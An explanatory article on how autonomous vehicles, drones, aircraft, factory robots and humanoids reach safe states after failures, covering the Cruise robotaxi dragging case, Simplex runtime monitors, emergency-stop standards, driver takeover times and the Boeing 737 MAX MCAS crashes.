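A multirotor drone's lowest safe state is a controlled landing, which needs power, working rotors and clear ground below. It has no equivalent of the straight stop, because if its motors stop at a height of 50 metres, it hits the ground at over 100 km/h, ignoring air resistance. After losing its radio link, a drone can usually fly home by itself. If it also loses satellite positioning, it may not be able to find its way, and hovering uses up the battery while the wind carries it off, so it may have to land wherever it is. A drone with eight rotors can usually land after losing one, but a drone with four can no longer hold its heading and will crash without special control software. Walking robots have a milder version of the problem, because they fall when someone cuts their power.

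An aeroplane has to keep moving through the air to stay up, so its safe state may be many kilometres away and its route has to be planned with that in mind. From a height of 1,000 metres in still air, a light aircraft that glides ten metres forward for every metre it descends can reach a field up to ten kilometres away. The pilot, or the autopilot's designer, has to know where that field is before the engine stops. Airlines plan twin-engine flights so that an aircraft can always reach an airport within an approved time on one engine. An autonomous drone's operator can apply the same rule by drawing a route that always has a landing site within range of the drone's battery after a failure.

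### The dispute over "minimal risk"

It remains unclear how far down the ranking a car can go and still reach a minimal risk condition. According to SAE International's taxonomy, this depends on the failure, the ODD and the conditions at the time. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, objected that this makes the term circular. If the condition is whatever state the car can manage at the time, every car that reliably stops has achieved it. A Level 3 system that stops in its lane when the driver fails to take over would then qualify as Level 4, leaving no systems at Level 3.

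Smith proposed distinguishing the *attainable* condition, which the car can reach in its current state, from the *expected* condition, which a properly working driving system could reach given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions may be a stop in the lane, since no driving system could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may also have to stop in its lane, but a working system could have driven it to the shoulder. In Smith's terms, the driving system has then failed, even if it did the best it could. He would require a Level 4 car to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

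The case for a flexible definition is that no single stopping place suits every machine. A campus shuttle at walking pace may not need a shoulder, and a rule that always required one could send a car that can't sense its surroundings across a lane of traffic to reach it. BSI notes that the form of the safe state depends heavily on the operational design domain (ODD). According to Highways News' *CCAV and BSI issue new guidance on safe stopping of automated vehicles*, most regulations and guidance call for stopping in a place that is "as safe as possible".

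This is a good answer to what the car should do at that moment, and Smith's attainable condition allows for it, but it is a poor way for a regulator to judge the design. A company that leaves out a backup power supply limits the conditions its cars can attain, yet under the flexible definition each resulting stop in a traffic lane still counts as a success. Using Smith's terms, a regulator could count how often a fleet's cars stop somewhere worse than where a working system would have stopped. The weak point, as Smith admits, is deciding which parts belong to the driving system. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to the system or to the car.

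After riding in robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco in early 2025, Smith suggested in *Comparing Robotaxis* that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it waits for remote help in an active lane where a human driver would not. He called the concept of a minimal risk condition "rather hopelessly confused".

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Both sides of that dispute assume that the car has a reasonably accurate picture of its situation. A Cruise robotaxi lacked one on the evening of 2 October 2023. The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing the street ahead against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

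The most detailed account comes from two firms that Cruise hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's behaviour using Cruise's data. Cruise published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

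Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the robotaxi first touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| +1.8 s | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves forward |
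| +5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about six metres |

The first impact may have been unavoidable. To miss her, the car would have had to command the brakes the instant she landed. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on what the car had hit, the point of impact and the apparent severity. It estimated the point of impact from the positions of objects the car had been tracking just before. Lidar supplied much of that information, but the lidars could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, classified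 the collision as a side impact and chose to stop in the outermost lane when it should have chosen an emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on, reaching about 12 km/h with the pedestrian underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not track them.

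Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In road-vehicle terminology, the problem was therefore an insufficiency. The dragging ended when a monitor that checks for faulty equipment detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The monitor put the car into a degraded state and the car stopped, even though the equipment was working.

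#### The aftermath

The pedestrian survived with serious injuries. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, including some who later briefed officials. In the first meetings with state and federal regulators, Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging and relied on a 45-second video to show it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings that day, and found no proof of intent to mislead. California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, said the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not determine for certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

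The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and one of its orders cited misrepresentation of safety information as well as the car's behaviour. Cruise halted its driverless fleet two days later and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It announced that its chief executive and two other senior leaders had left since the crash, and that nine more people had left in December. In September 2024, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty in its *Consent Order* because Cruise had left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

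### Choosing a fallback on a wrong picture

Pulling over out of traffic is normally better than blocking a lane, which is why it ranks higher. But a ranking based on location can't help a car that is wrong about what is around it. The software also has to allow for the harm that each fallback would do if its picture were wrong. Let p be the chance that someone is under or against the car, C the harm of moving in that case, and B the benefit of clearing the lane. The car should move only if, roughly,

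p × C < B

If dragging a person does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a city lane for half an hour, the software needs to be 99.99 percent sure that nobody is there before it moves the car. The Cruise car had hit something 0.3 seconds after it last correctly classified a pedestrian nearby, so it had no basis for that confidence. On a railway crossing with a train approaching, staying put would do far more harm, and moving might be right despite the doubt.

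The definitions also need to cover danger after a crash. SAE International defines the minimal risk condition by the risk of a crash, but much of the danger here came afterwards. BSI refers to a collision "or other loss", which covers a person trapped under a car. Smith's rule about leaving the traffic lanes would also work if a trapped person counts as something in the driving environment that prevents the move.

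If a car hits a person, or something it cannot identify, it could stay still until someone has looked through its cameras. On a city street, that would usually hold up traffic for only a few minutes. The Cruise car's first stop was far too short for anyone to intervene. According to notes from an internal review that Quinn Emanuel cites, one remote assistant saw that the car was already pulling over. Cruise said that with its later software update, the car would have stayed where it was.

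Cruise estimated that the original software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5 and 39 percent, so road mileage alone would probably not have revealed the flaw in time. A test in which the car hit a dummy lying in its path might have revealed it within hours.

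## Detecting degradation and switching to a backup controller

A fallback has to start early enough to work. The check that stopped the Cruise car compared wheel speeds, and it triggered only after the car had begun to drag the pedestrian. Many designs therefore include a component that only decides when to take control away from the normal controller, and a simple backup that can take over.

The best-known arrangement, the Simplex architecture, pairs a main controller that nobody can fully verify, often a neural network, with a backup simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. The backup may do little more than brake. A runtime monitor checks the machine many times a second, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the motors and brakes. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a proposal for testing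 new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. In aviation the architecture is called runtime assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to apply it.

With this design, the safety argument rests on the monitor, the backup and the switch rather than on the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends the design for learned controllers because testing and verification can't cover every situation such a controller will meet.

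### One control cycle

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a parcel robot that travels at up to 1.5 m/s and must stay within one metre of its planned path. It repeats the same steps every 50 milliseconds:

1. The main controller proposes a speed and a turning rate.
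2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be a short time later if it followed that command.
3. The monitor looks up whether a backup controller could bring the robot back to the path from there without breaking the one-metre limit. The researchers worked out these answers in advance for bends of different sharpness.
4. If a backup could do it, the robot carries out the command, and the monitor stores which backup passed the test.
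5. If no backup could, the command never reaches the motors, and the backup that passed in the previous cycle takes over.

The robot carries out a command only after the monitor has found a backup that can recover from the result, so recovery should always be possible.

### When to switch

The monitor must hand over while the backup can still keep the machine within its safe set, the conditions the designers accept, such as no collision or no more than a metre off the path. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s towards a wall 15 metres away is still in the safe set, but if it can brake at only 3 m/s², it is already too late for the backup to prevent a collision by braking.

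For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the stopping-distance formula behind the speed caps gives the minimum switching distance:

d = v·τ + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, a the braking rate and τ the total delay. The delay runs from the sensor measurement to the moment the brakes take hold, and includes the wait for the monitor's next check. At 10 m/s, with a total delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², the car covers 3 metres before it starts to slow and 16.7 metres while braking. The monitor has to switch at least 19.7 metres from the obstacle.

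The margin also has to cover errors in the monitor's predictions. Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations using the same simplified equations as the monitor, and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. Looking one cycle ahead kept the simulated robot within a metre of its path every time. On the real robot, a one-cycle look-ahead let it stray by as much as 11 metres, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. With ten cycles, or half a second, the robot still strayed more than a metre three times. With fifteen cycles, it stayed within 0.7 metres through 70 interventions.

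The proof covered only the equations, so the team had to find the real robot's margin by experiment. Even with no failures in seventy interventions, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The researchers then gave the robot a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with a look-ahead of twelve cycles. In three runs on an urban track, the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot never strayed more than 41 centimetres. These figures exclude the start and end of each run, where jumps in the planned path triggered the backup. The network stayed in control for nearly all of the measured time, but three interventions provide little evidence that the system is safe.

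Jäger and colleagues chose to switch controllers outright rather than use a safety filter or blend the two controllers' commands. A safety filter changes each command just enough to make it safe, but it can turn on and off repeatedly near the safety boundary, and its calculation may not finish in time. Blending can produce a command that is worse than either controller's own. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it.

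### What the monitor checks

Besides position and speed, a monitor needs information about hardware health. It can check for missing data and track voltages, temperatures and timing. Neural networks often run on ordinary operating systems, where their results sometimes arrive late. Nesti and colleagues' design can switch to the backup controller when that happens.

Comparing sensors reveals faults that no single sensor would show. If a robot's wheel sensors indicate 1.5 m/s and its cameras indicate 0.5 m/s, at least one is wrong. With only two sources, the monitor can't determine which, so it has to act on the more dangerous possibility. With a third source, a majority vote can identify the faulty one, unless two are wrong in the same way, as when rain affects both.

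Checks for unfamiliar inputs measure how closely an input, such as a camera image, resembles the network's training data. They target insufficiencies rather than faults and are less dependable, because an odd-looking street may be harmless and a network can misread an ordinary one. Nesti and colleagues mention these checks but leave them for later work.

The monitor can also compare light, rain and location with the limits of the operating envelope, and apply a reduced envelope before the situation becomes urgent. Earlier systems mostly checked for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check of whether a command leaves the rest of the trip feasible. For example, a turn could be clear of traffic but take the vehicle somewhere it doesn't have enough charge to leave.

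### Missed alarms and false alarms

Because a monitor checks so often, even a tiny error rate per check adds up. A monitor that checks twenty times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a robot will switch to its backup controller unnecessarily about once every 14 hours, and a fleet of twenty robots will do so about three times every two hours.

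A designer can require three failed checks in a row before switching, which nearly eliminates false alarms from random noise. But this adds a tenth of a second of delay, so the car in the example would have to switch a metre earlier. The requirement also doesn't help when a low sun blinds a camera for ten seconds.

Jäger and colleagues faced the same trade-off when their monitor estimated how sharply the path ahead was bending. With few points along the path, the monitor reacted to noise. Using many points smoothed out the noise but could understate a sudden bend, so the monitor might miss a danger. They used many points on the real robot and still got a false alarm when the navigation software redrew the path.

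Responding in stages can make false alarms less disruptive. Nesti and colleagues had a neural network drive a rover along a corridor, with three warning zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone triggered a stop. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because the network normally couldn't command more than 1 m/s.

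### Handing control back

If the parcel robot's backup takes over at 60 centimetres off the path and returns control at 59, a main controller that still has its fault steers outwards again at once. The robot can then change controllers several times a second, which jerks the steering and wears the motors. If the backup instead keeps control until the robot is within 20 centimetres of the path, a robot that drifts sideways at 20 centimetres a second takes two seconds to reach the 60-centimetre limit again. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

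A delay before returning control handles intermittent readings. A loose connector, for example, may work for half a second and then fail again, so the monitor might wait for five seconds of good data.

In Jäger and colleagues' simulations, tightening the return threshold by up to 20 percent made no consistent difference, probably because their robot already had to return to a region much smaller than the one where the main controller was allowed to drive. They also argue that, in theory, no delay is necessary once the robot is inside that region.

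If the fault is permanent, hysteresis and a delay slow the oscillation but don't stop it. The monitor should count handovers and, after perhaps the third in ten minutes, keep the backup in control until someone has found the cause. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, a human operator has to acknowledge every safety stop before the network can drive again.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

US Air Force fighters have used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The pilot is the main controller, and pilots can black out in hard turns, lose track of the horizon or concentrate too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a controllable aircraft flew into the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent,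 it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, but the pilot can override it.

The switching rule works as it does for the car. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses 125 metres of height for every second it takes to roll level, then roughly another 210 metres in the pull-up. If the roll takes one second, the recovery must begin at least 335 metres above the ground.

Starting the recovery earlier would add margin, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a pilot who is repeatedly pulled out of normal manoeuvres may switch the system off. One design rule listed by Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, is that Auto GCAS should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

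Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, in a fleet of more than 600 equipped aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. Both organisations helped to develop it, and the count of saves excludes any crashes it failed to prevent. The individual cases are still strong evidence. In one, a student pilot blacked out during a training flight in Arizona, and the system had begun to level the diving aircraft when the pilot regained consciousness.

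More air forces are now installing Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* covers the US Navy's plans, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will get the system soon.

An F-16 lost its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) when the pilot needed it, shortly after leaving Osan Air Base in South Korea on 6 May 2023. Eleven seconds after take-off, in cloud, the aircraft lost part of its electrical power. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the main horizon display kept moving but was wrong, and no warning appeared. At the same moment, the aircraft reported that Auto GCAS had failed. The backup horizon display was also inaccurate, according to Air & Space Forces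 Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The pilot could not tell which way was up and ejected about 216 metres above the ground.

Shutting down was probably the right response for Auto GCAS, since a pull-up based on a false horizon could cause a crash. But a machine that has lost its monitor is degraded even if it still drives or flies perfectly. An autonomous machine should then move to a safe state, because nothing is left to catch the main controller's mistakes.

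### Shared sensors and weak backups

The Osan crash was a common-cause failure, and a hypothetical example shows how much such failures matter. Suppose a main controller gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 such commands. If the controller and monitor fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 hours. But suppose 2 percent of the dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, so it misses all of those. A dangerous command then gets through about once in 4,800 hours. Cutting the monitor's miss rate for the other commands tenfold would raise that figure only to about 5,000 hours.

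Nesti and colleagues separated their monitor from the neural network in software and gave the monitor its own processors and no internet connection. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits still held. But the monitor and the network rely on the same lidar. If the lidar failed to detect a glass door, the network would drive at the door and the monitor would not stop it. Bad lidar readings contributed to two Amazon drone crashes in rain in December 2024.

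*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned component tend to share its design errors, so a backup should use different algorithms or sensors. The paper applies the Simplex idea to perception and has the learned and safety components cooperate. Cooperation could prevent some unnecessary switches, but errors can also spread through each exchange of data.

The backup may be impaired as well. If a fault cuts the example car's braking from 3 to 2 m/s² and the monitor still uses 3, it will switch at 19.7 metres and the car will hit the obstacle at about 21 km/h. With the correct figure, it would switch at 28 metres. The monitor needs an up-to-date estimate of braking capacity.

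A backup that rarely runs can also fail without anyone noticing. If it breaks on average once in 10,000 hours and technicians test it once a year, which is every 3,000 hours of operation, it will be out of order about 14 percent of the time. Testing it before every ten-hour shift cuts that to 0.05 percent.

### Crowded places

The parcel robot's safe region was fairly easy to calculate because two numbers, its distance from the path and its heading error, described its state. Even so, a laptop needed about 100 minutes to calculate it for each version of the backup. Each pedestrian adds four more numbers, two for position and two for velocity. If each number can take 20 values, the robot alone has 400 possible states, and the robot with one pedestrian has 64 million. The Department of Defense guidebook calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check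 it in real time.

Assuming the worst about every pedestrian simplifies the calculation but can make the machine useless. The car travelling at 10 m/s takes 3.6 seconds to stop, including the delay. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s could cover about seven metres in that time. The monitor would therefore have to brake for anyone within seven metres of the car's path, which on many city streets includes everyone on the pavement.

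Designers usually assume that most people on the pavement will stay there, and the backup's guarantee holds only if they do. At 3 m/s, the car stops in 1.3 seconds and the worst-case distance shrinks to 2.6 metres. An operator can therefore rely much less on that assumption by starting on streets where 3 m/s is fast enough.

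## Override by a person at the machine

A runtime monitor checks only for problems its designers anticipated. Someone standing beside the machine may smell burning or see a child crawl underneath, and needs a way to step in. Engineers distinguish three kinds of intervention. In an emergency stop, a person sees a danger and presses a button, which takes almost no skill. In a protective stop, a sensor or gate switch automatically halts the machine when someone comes too close. In a takeover, a person starts to steer, brake or fly the machine, which can take a great deal of skill, often within seconds.

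Most rules for the two kinds of stop come from factories, where people have worked near robots for decades.

### Emergency and protective stops

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to work at all times and to override every other command. Resetting the button must not restart the machine. The standard exempts hand-held machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

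An emergency stop is a poor main safeguard because a person may not reach it in time. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse, describes it as a backup for emergencies only. If the delivery robot is rolling towards a toddler at 1.5 m/s, and a bystander needs one second to grasp what is happening and two more to reach the stop button, the robot travels 4.5 metres in that time. Factory designers therefore rely first on fences and protective stops.

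The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) has thoroughly revised. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default reliability for several of its safety functions:

| Function | Trigger | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses the button | All hazardous functions stop | PL c |
| Protective stop | A gate switch, light curtain or scanner | The functions that the device guards against stop | PL d |
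| Enabling function | A person releases or squeezes a hand-held switch | Protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | A person selects manual mode | No faster than 250 mm/s | PL d |

A function at performance level (PL) c may fail dangerously up to three times in a million hours, and one at PL d up to once. The emergency stop has the looser requirement because months can pass between real emergencies, while workers might walk into a robot's area fifty times a day and trust the protective stop each time. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

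The new edition also requires a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift. It should halt the robot without, for example, dropping the load. One aim is to discourage workers from using the emergency button for routine stops. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts of the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume it meets the corresponding EU safety requirements.

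### What happens to the power

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric summarises in its product guidance.

| Category | Sequence | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Mechanical brakes, or enough friction |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then power goes off | Motors and their controller, until the machine is at rest |
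| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest, and power stays on | Motors and their controller, for the whole stop |

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but nothing controls the machine's path as it slows down. *Stop Categories*, an engineering article, warns that vertical axes, such as those in an arm, can also drop when the power goes, so they may need a mechanical brake. Category 1 keeps the machine under control as it slows down, but it depends on the motor controller, which may be the part that has failed. A designer can add a timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second, whether or not the arm has stopped.

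An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is common for protective stops, because the robot can resume quickly once the person has left. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, the system must keep checking that the robot stays still, and any movement must trigger an immediate stop. The robot may resume without a restart button only if the system has confirmed that nobody is in the area.

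OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. The halted mine trucks in Western Australia moved off for a similar reason when their protective bubble disappeared.

### The distance to keep from people

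A protective stop has to begin while the person is still far enough away. The international rules give the minimum distance as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, respectively. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* replaces the first three terms with speeds and times, and treats Z_r as negligible because it is typically a tenth of a millimetre.

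In this example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is approaching them at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then slows at a constant rate to a standstill in another 0.4 seconds.

- The person walks for 0.5 seconds and covers 0.8 metres.
- The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes.
- It covers another 0.2 metres while braking.

The core distance is therefore 1.1 metres. If a hand can get 20 centimetres into the area before the scanner detects it, and the scanner can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the robot must begin stopping at 1.4 metres.

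Most of that distance comes from the person's walking, so any delay adds considerably to it. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe separate observer systems in the robot's work area that do the monitoring, and their processing time counts as reaction time. A camera system that adds 0.2 seconds adds half a metre to the distance.

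Speed matters even more. With the same braking force, a robot moving at 2 m/s needs a core distance of 2.4 metres, while one moving at 0.25 m/s needs only 0.36 metres. The formula also depends on the assumed walking speed. If someone runs at the robot at 3 m/s and it starts to react when the person is 1.1 metres away, the robot will still be moving at about 0.5 m/s when they meet.

Needless stops reduce production. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that an object entering the area may be another robot or a driverless cart. A system that can tell these machines from people could let the robot work closer to them, but mistaking a person for a cart would be dangerous.

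Some robots may touch people if the force and pressure stay below set limits. OSHA notes that designers often combine these limits with changes in speed, so that the robot works fast while nobody is near and slows to a harmless speed when someone approaches. The limits are different for a push, which a person can move away from, and a clamp, which holds them in place. Stopping the robot can leave a clamped person trapped under an arm that is now holding its position. ISO 10218 therefore has a separate provision for moving the robot without drive power, and rescuers need to know how to do this.

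### Working within the robot's reach

Programmers and repair staff sometimes have to work within reach of a moving robot arm, so a minimum distance can't protect them. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming or maintenance rather than normal production. Workers may also send the arm the wrong way, because the robot's left is on the right-hand side of someone facing it.

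For this work the robot goes into manual mode, which limits it to 250 mm/s. If a worker takes half a second to react, the arm moves about 14 centimetres before it stops, compared with 70 centimetres at 1 m/s. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, explains that a safety function must monitor this speed on all but the weakest robots. Without this monitoring, a software fault could make the arm exceed the limit the worker relies on.

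The worker also holds a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the worker keeps the switch in its middle position, and it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder. The US robot standard, quoted in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*, justifies this with tests in which people in an emergency either let go of what they were holding or gripped it more tightly. A two-position switch would keep the robot running if the worker gripped more tightly.

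The three-position enabling switch is a rare override that works better when the person panics, and it has uses outside robot programming. IDEC, which makes these switches, suggests in *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* using them on other machinery that people must be able to stop. A tester who walks behind a new delivery robot could carry one, for instance, as long as the robot also stops when it loses the switch's radio signal.

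### Robots that fall over

Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 m/s has about 35 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, it releases about 550 joules. Cutting its power with a category 0 stop would therefore replace a small hazard with one roughly sixteen times as large. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples stiffly, its head hits the floor at about 25 km/h. Limp joints would soften the impact, but not by an amount a bystander could rely on.

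The position of the stop button also matters, because anyone who presses a button on the robot's back is standing where the robot may land.

A category 1 stop suits these machines better. The robot takes a step or two to lose speed, kneels or sits down, and then switches off its motors. But this depends on the legs, the balance sensors and the software that controls them, and a person may be pressing the button because one of those has failed. Keeping people out of the robot's falling range guards against that case. If the humanoid reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes a second to stop walking, the formula gives a core distance of about 2.4 metres. Adding 1.7 metres for a fall brings the total to about four metres, which is wider than many factory aisles.

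Existing standards leave a gap here. According to the proposal BSI published for a new one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not address industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026, according to ISO, and applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover how companies install such robots.

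Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told a conference that the group aims to publish the humanoid safety standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Franklin called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard.

Manufacturers are moving faster, with China alone producing more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expecting to exceed 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The proposed standard would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, but it covers issues such as privacy and emotional dependence, not falls.

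Some technology for detecting people is further along. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm had been certified to ISO 10218-1 for high-speed work without a fence. The arm senses objects around it and adjusts its speed. The company presents this as a foundation for safe humanoids. The sensing might well carry over, but the stop may not, because the MR-1 is a fixed arm and doesn't have to keep its balance when it stops.

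### Taking over control

When stopping is impossible or unsafe, as in an aircraft or a fast motorway lane, the person may have to take over control instead. Researchers have studied takeovers most in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. In each study, a car drove itself while the participant had hands and feet off the controls. The researchers timed how long the participant took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or hazard appeared. Only five of the studies used real cars.

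The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s covers 82 metres. But the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
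| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Six or more |

People also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, though not necessarily because they were less able to respond. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, participants took almost 20 seconds on average, probably because they saw no reason to hurry. In another, participants took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign.

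A designer should not set the warning time from these averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can be much slower than the mean, and that the collisions come from those outliers. If takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of reaction times, then one driver in a hundred needs more than 8 seconds and one in a thousand more than 11. This is consistent with earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite, one of which found less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while another considered 10 seconds adequate.

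Real drivers may well be even slower. Participants in an experiment on automated driving usually suspect that something will happen, and many have just practised. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has neither advantage.

The studies in the meta-analysis also measured when people acted, not whether they did the right thing. Later researchers have looked more at how well people drive after a takeover, but they have used so many different measures that their findings are hard to combine.

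### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that a crew can respond within seconds and still lose the aircraft. Boeing had fitted the plane with larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. Pilots could counter each movement with a switch on the control wheel, or use two cutout switches to disable the motor that moved the tail.

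On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The false reading set off a device that shakes the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, it also triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than twenty times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

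A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After the motor had run several times, the captain turned it off with the cutout switches. The problem returned when the captain turned the motor back on, so the captain cut it out for the rest of the flight. The crew flew by hand and landed.

In November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed in a similar way. The captain began to counter the first nose-down movement about three seconds after it ended, and the crew soon used the cutout switches. But the nose was still trimmed down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, flight data indicated that the motor was back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board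 died.

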